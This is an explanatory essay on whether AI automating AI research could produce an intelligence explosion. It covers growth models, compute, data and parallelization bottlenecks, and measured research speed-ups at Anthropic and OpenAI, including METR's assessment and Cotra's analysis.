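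He thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. At first it is exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, which could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

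### What measurements can show

Even an infinite score might mean less than it seems to. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only reached 100%. Similarly, an infinite METR time horizon would mean that AI could do the kinds of task METR tests at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. The standard model has a related weakness. Because A usually measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord says researchers have yet to model an explosion in intelligence itself.

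A rising growth rate isn't enough to identify a singularity either. Suppose that some measure of AI rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, although someone who knew only the standard model would conclude that it was heading there. A singularity depends on everything that happens later, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the future. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but Ord thinks it is limited evidence, especially when rough measurements put r close to 1.

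Progress could be dangerously fast without a singularity, even if automation only sped up AI research by a constant factor of ten. Ord suggests watching how the returns to research change over time, and how far and how fast generation time can fall. He also suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

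## What could slow or stop the loop

The standard equation leaves out most of what AI research needs besides researchers. Researchers need chips for experiments, data for training and months for training runs to finish, and some of their work may be hard to automate. Any of these limits could stop progress from accelerating even if r is above 1, and there is little good evidence on any of them.

### Compute for experiments

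If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no new chips to run experiments on, how much faster it made progress would depend on whether extra thinking could make up for the shortage of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a business changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When wages rise, a café can buy a dishwasher and pay fewer people to wash up, so its elasticity is high. A taxi company still needs one driver for each car on the road when drivers' wages rise, so its elasticity is close to zero.

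Extra labour can keep raising research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but the supply of compute sets a ceiling if σ is below 1. The table shows what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays the same, assuming the two have equal weight in the standard formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after a thousandfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times greater |
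| 1 | about 32 times greater |
| 0.5 | just under twice as great |
| 0 | unchanged |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

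Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to experiment on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those experiments take more computing power as models grow. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would be almost useless without extra experiments.

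Under the first estimate, an explosion requires only the familiar condition that r is above 1. An explosion under the second estimate would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and compute prices, model sizes and staff numbers all changed together. Research compute, the most important variable, is also largely a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, so one of the two inputs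 in the second version never varies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would do no harm, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be badly off.

An AI company could measure how labour and compute affect its research progress by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

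Companies might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones as models grew.

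Past discoveries offer a little more evidence. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing faster than that, so the increase matters most if the supply stops growing. Barnett still thinks limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically.

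### Improvements that work best at large scale

Even a well-tested idea may help little without a large training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. To match the transformer's performance, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute in training runs of 10^15 operations, and about 28 times as much in runs of 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 gives a figure of about 91 times. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers could discover ideas like this but have too little compute to benefit much from them.

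The most useful innovations from the Chinese company DeepSeek also worked best at scale, even though it trained DeepSeek-V3 with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI notes that the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for a comparable Llama model, and on weaker chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many improvements that work at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies expected to have more chips each year and had little reason to study methods that suit small training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for those methods instead, as university researchers already do to some extent.

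Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that growth in compute does inflate measurements of software progress, but probably only a little. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, guesses that AI companies measure their software progress every few months, and compute grows only modestly in that time. Companies could check his guess by testing the same new methods at several sizes of training run and publishing the results.

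Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also sees a large role for software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a method that saves enormous amounts of compute in training may have taken thousands of experiments to find. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that progress hasn't come simply from bigger training runs, but it doesn't show much about how fast companies would find new methods if their supply of chips stopped growing.

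Compute may not stay fixed. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and better AI could raise it further, allowing the companies to buy more chips. This loop would be slower than one that needs only software. Local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could slow it more.

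### Work that is hard to automate

Thorstad's example, in which instantly automating nine-tenths of a process makes it only ten times faster, is a case of Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI. The speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster AI does it.

| Share of work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
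|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

The ceiling in the last column doubles whenever the share of research not yet automated halves. Automating the first half of research therefore doubles the ceiling, as does going from 90% to 95%. If automation advanced steadily, its effects could be small for years and then become very large within months, but the middle column shows that this happens only if AI is also extremely fast at the work it takes over.

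The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and spending on data.

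Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually change the mix when part of it takes almost no effort. A team that no longer has to write its own code can choose projects that need huge amounts of code and little human judgement, and get more from AI than the formula predicts. But the work left for people may be the most important part, such as deciding which of a hundred possible experiments is worth running.

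Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on improvements to AI itself. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, the total only halves. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. AI will probably make the fastest gains where it can easily check its results, so Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall unless AI also starts improving the harder parts.

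An explosion could still happen with some tasks remaining hard to automate if people's share of the work shrinks fast enough. It can in Tadepalli's model, where AI never takes over every task. Chan and colleagues cite another model, covering both software and chips, that leads to the same conclusion. They also say researchers lack data on which tasks will remain difficult. Epoch AI has made a start by listing more than sixty tasks in AI research and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. If researchers repeated the ratings regularly and recorded how long people spend on each task, they could tell whether the human share was halving or staying the same.

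### Training runs that take months

Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how much training runs of three months or more would slow automated research. Suppose a company takes six months to produce a new generation of AI and spends three of them on the main training run. Even if AI did everything else instantly, each generation would still take three months, so the company could release new generations at most twice as often.

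A company can avoid repeating a long training run by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, which takes much less time. It can also use more efficient training to finish sooner. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the company can reach that level in half the time. However, a company facing competition may prefer to train for the full three months and get a better model. Each generation would then improve by more, but the time between generations would stay long.

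How well the first approach works depends on how much of AI's progress comes after pretraining, the initial stage of training. The pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic recently published could help estimate that share. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If AI's abilities keep rising quickly while loss falls slowly, companies are getting much of their progress from later stages of training and have less need to wait for new pretraining runs. Comparing several models built on the same pretraining run would be a more direct test.

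### Data and feedback from the physical world

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can also write examples to teach an AI what they can do themselves, but they may struggle to write them for an AI that is better than they are.

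In mathematics and programming, AI companies have partly escaped this limit with reinforcement learning, because software can check a model's answers. Much of AI research suits this approach because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it runs faster. When a model proposes a new drug, researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results may be hard to interpret. AI could therefore become much better at improving software while learning biology slowly.

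Researchers agree less about how much data has mattered for past progress. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, some of the gains can't be repeated. For example, companies can remove bad material from their training text only once, although AI could keep designing new practice problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, so that data need not become a bottleneck.

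A company could test whether new data matters more than new methods by training one model with new methods on old data and another with old methods on new data. If the second model improved more, that would support Millidge. Outsiders can't even estimate the importance of data from what companies pay for it, because almost no figures on that spending are public.

### Limits on working in parallel

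Two research teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one, whereas two identical factories make twice as many cars as one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of an intelligence explosion don't adequately account for this. The standard equation allows for some duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion.

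In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, but a good simulator would help them work faster by letting them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls anything that helps researchers divide their work and combine the results "parallelization technology". In his model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

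He describes three possible outcomes. If this technology improves at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but still faster than software overall, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress but can't keep it accelerating.

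Every copy of an AI researcher starts with the same knowledge, and copies can share code and experiment records immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination over human teams. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Further training could eventually make AI researchers more varied than a human team, but it would do less to shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last.

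To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see when extra agents began to repeat each other's work, and how much the groups gained from better coordination tools. He suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test that METR has already run on NanoGPT. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have run out of easy ideas. METR increased the agents' budget instead of comparing groups of different sizes over a fixed period, so the test can't show whether the gains levelled off because of a limit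 on parallel work or because the problem grew harder.

### How strong the loop would need to be

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates the loop's strength with a model Cunningham and colleagues published in July, in which acceleration sustains itself when r multiplied by the effect of software on capability and the effect of capability on research effort is above 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2 in that model.

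Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives about 0.6, even with a productivity figure they think is too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's capability index. By the paper's threshold, the loop would have been self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The result depends heavily on how much AI has helped researchers and how fast software is improving. The table shows the product recalculated for the period since February 2025, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while some Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. Estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year.

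| Productivity gain from AI | Product if software improves threefold a year | Product if it improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

In the top left corner, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself, which is in the middle of Naam's range, while in the bottom right it already does. The bottom row is the least believable, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of research. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable, but a modest change in uncertain numbers can remove most of the gap he describes.

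The table also gives averages for a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the fourfold figure were right, and productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold during the last four of the 16 points, the gain would have been about 19% per point over those four points, above the 15% threshold, even though the average was only 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

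Naam also argues that measurements of AI progress show no runaway acceleration. Nearly two months earlier, Gregory Lewis (2026) had raised a general objection in *General capability* that applies to Naam's charts. One extra degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but no measure of AI has units like that, so an extra point may represent a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. Progress that looks steady on one index could therefore look explosive on another. Two months after Naam's essay came out, Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research.

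Lewis's objection is much less damaging to the estimate of the loop's strength, because the index's units cancel out. If Epoch AI made each point on its index half as large, the same software improvement would raise AI's score by twice as many points, but each point would raise research effort by half as much, so the product would stay the same. Errors in measuring how much AI helps researchers don't cancel out.

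In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill leave open the possibility of a long and rapid acceleration because they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data is needed. A company could provide some by randomly giving its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much they discovered. The trial would have to be large to detect a 15% difference, and it would have to measure research progress, since teams can write far more code without finding anything new. The company would also need to publish how fast its software and research inputs were growing, because the 15% threshold depends on r.

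## What has been measured inside AI companies

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI helps the people who build it, and almost all the direct evidence on this comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published figures about their own research in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's. AI now does much of the daily work at both companies and is probably making Anthropic's models improve faster, though outsiders can check very little of this.

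### Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. That share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In October, Infobae reported, citing Anthropic's filing to sell shares, that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and that each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

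Coding is only part of AI research, so in September Anthropic also estimated how much of the whole job AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, and at level 5 no human is involved.

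By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. It did none fully autonomously. These figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own contribution, and they don't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone at most 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Claude also speeds up much of the other 74%, but by an unknown amount.

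Favaro and Clark describe two tests of Claude's research skill. In the first, Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In the second, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

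Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another Claude compare its suggested next step with the researcher's. The second Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful as a second opinion when a researcher has gone wrong, but it is still a poor replacement for a researcher with good judgement.

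### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), an article by the AI news outlet 机器之心, gives the main figures from OpenAI's internal data. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used about $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent may spend hours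 waiting for an experiment or pursuing an idea that a good researcher would have rejected, or it may finish a day's work in twenty minutes.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives more detail on what agents can and can't do. Agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tests is about a working week, so real research at OpenAI seems considerably harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

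### What code and staff estimates can show

Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate the gain it implies. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, then applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

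Such a result can arise in a simple model. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job and research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, all else equal. Eight times as much code then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If half of the new lines are padding, research output only doubles.

The later figure is a reason to doubt that a line of code is worth what it used to be. In the same model, 45 times as much code would produce 6.7 times as much research, so researchers would have become more than twice as productive between spring and summer. More likely, Anthropic counts code differently in its filing, or AI now writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. As an example of such work, Favaro and Clark report that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the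 job would have taken a person four years.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported was the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff, who compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be no worse off if it lost all its AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

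People may be reporting how much faster they finish tasks rather than how much more they achieve. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported a median gain of 3x in speed, but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take may need only two of them.

Surveys are weak evidence for reassuring conclusions too. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

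### Programmers outside the AI companies

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised ordinary programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If extra code increased research at Anthropic as weakly as it increased those releases, eight times as much code would mean only about 1.7 times as much research, less than any of Kwa's models predict. The comparison is rough, because a software release also needs testing, design and a reason for people to want it, whereas researchers can learn from an experiment as soon as it finishes.

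METR's trial of experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools made them 20% slower between February and June 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial that August with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that its results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained probably benefited less from it, so the trial likely underestimated the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

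### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve and then ask why. METR attempted this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

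METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

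METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. This guess is less certain than the measurement of the speed-up itself. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR also believes factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

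Readers can't judge this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides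 compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe.

Anthropic seems to have been cautious in public about its most important figure, how much AI speeds up research, even though Salvaggio distrusts the company's figures because of the share sale. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR used the private data to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

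Anthropic could have other reasons to stay below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at about that level, and the company wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a separate review of the August risk report (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Salvaggio's general objection applies even if Anthropic isn't exaggerating, because the company still decides which numbers the public sees.

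### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. She drew this conclusion from an assessment by her METR colleagues, but she had no part in that work and saw only the public version.

Cotra's argument starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. Suppose that software used to contribute two units of progress a year and compute one. To double the total from three to six while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute five, 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

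Finding better software takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so doubling only the labour makes discovery √2 times as fast. Making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast through labour alone would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. By this she means researchers who think, read, write and do everything else 4 to 9 times as fast, not 4 to 9 times as many researchers.

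The table starts from a software speed-up of 2.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Software must improve | Labour must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubled, software supplied two-thirds of it before, labour and experiments matter equally | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied all earlier progress | 2 times | 4 times |
| Software supplied half of earlier progress | 3 times | 9 times |
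| AI caused only 80% of the speed-up | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 1.1 times as fast | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Labour replaces experiments poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.5 times | no amount is enough |

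On the low estimate of the overall speed-up, which includes all developers, researchers need to be only 2.6 times as fast, not far above what people in METR's survey reported. Faster labour might not explain the speed-up at all, though. If extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, as in the last row, AI must have helped in some other way, such as by getting more information out of each experiment.

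Cotra reaches tenfold by adding that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Suppose that software used to improve threefold a year and now improves twice as fast, and that each doubling of software quality doubles the research effort needed to sustain a given growth rate. Researchers would then have to be 4 times as productive at the start, 10 times after five months and 36 times after a year. Nobody at Anthropic has reported a figure close to 36, so either AI has been the main cause of the speedup for much less than a year, as METR's view of late 2025 suggests, or good ideas are running out more slowly than this calculation assumes.

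Cotra points out that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they gave these estimates by reacting with emoji to informal Slack polls, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. They add little support to an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16 times or more.

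Even a modest version of Cotra's result would surprise many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### A single jump or a compounding speed-up

The rapid rise in Anthropic's scores could be due to one unusually good model, after which progress would return to its old pace. It could also reflect a lasting change to a faster pace, or a pace that keeps increasing as each model helps build the next.

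Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that its lead may be temporary if Anthropic trained it with more compute than the trend suggests, and that tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks may have inflated the lead. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that explanation, and the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

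In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, combined with growth 1.63 times as fast afterwards as before, also fits the data quite well. On that fit, even if Mythos was exceptional, the faster progress after it would still need explaining.

Progress at Anthropic has probably been faster for about a year, and in recent months AI has probably been the main reason. Nobody has shown that the speed-up is compounding. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, which can't show whether the pace was still rising by the end of the later period. A company can also double its pace once even if the loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself.

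Some signs point to compounding. Claude's share of the research work rose quickly between February and August, and if ideas are getting harder to find, even maintaining a doubled pace requires AI to contribute more each month. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and researchers told METR they had seen only "signs of life".

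Another six months of data would help. On METR's trend, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, so at a steady pace it would gain 14 or 15 points by the spring. A gain of 20 or more without faster growth in compute would be good evidence of compounding, especially if other companies' models showed the same pattern. The test may not stay useful for long, because Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the index's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

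## What an intelligence explosion would change outside AI

Better AI changes the world only when people or machines act on its output, and economists disagree widely about how much economic growth would follow. In one 2026 model, growth becomes infinite within six years, while in another, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their present trend. Some of the dangers don't depend on economic growth, so they could arrive before most of the benefits.

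### Why automation could make growth jump

In a standard economic model, output depends on technology, workers and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). If capital earns a third of all income, doubling it raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to run the new machines. Growth from investment alone therefore fades. But if machines can also do the workers' jobs, including building more machines, doubling the capital doubles output.

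How fast such an economy grows depends on how quickly the output of its machines funds more machines. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Capital then grows by 0.4 × 20% − 5%, or 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. Growth rises to 11% if better technology doubles what each dollar of capital produces, and to 27% if it doubles again. Investing half of output would bring 15% growth even without better technology.

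Trammell and Korinek expect fully automated production alone to raise growth dramatically. They also expect workers to receive a much smaller share of income. Wages could still rise, because a small share of a vastly larger output may be more than workers earn now, but they could also fall.

Automating research adds another source of growth. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines while improving its ideas more than doubles its output. Growth has stayed modest partly because the number of researchers rises slowly while new ideas get harder to find. If AI could do the research, a country could spend its new wealth on chips, run more AI researchers on them and become richer still. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both research and the production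 of goods, though tasks that resist automation might prevent it.

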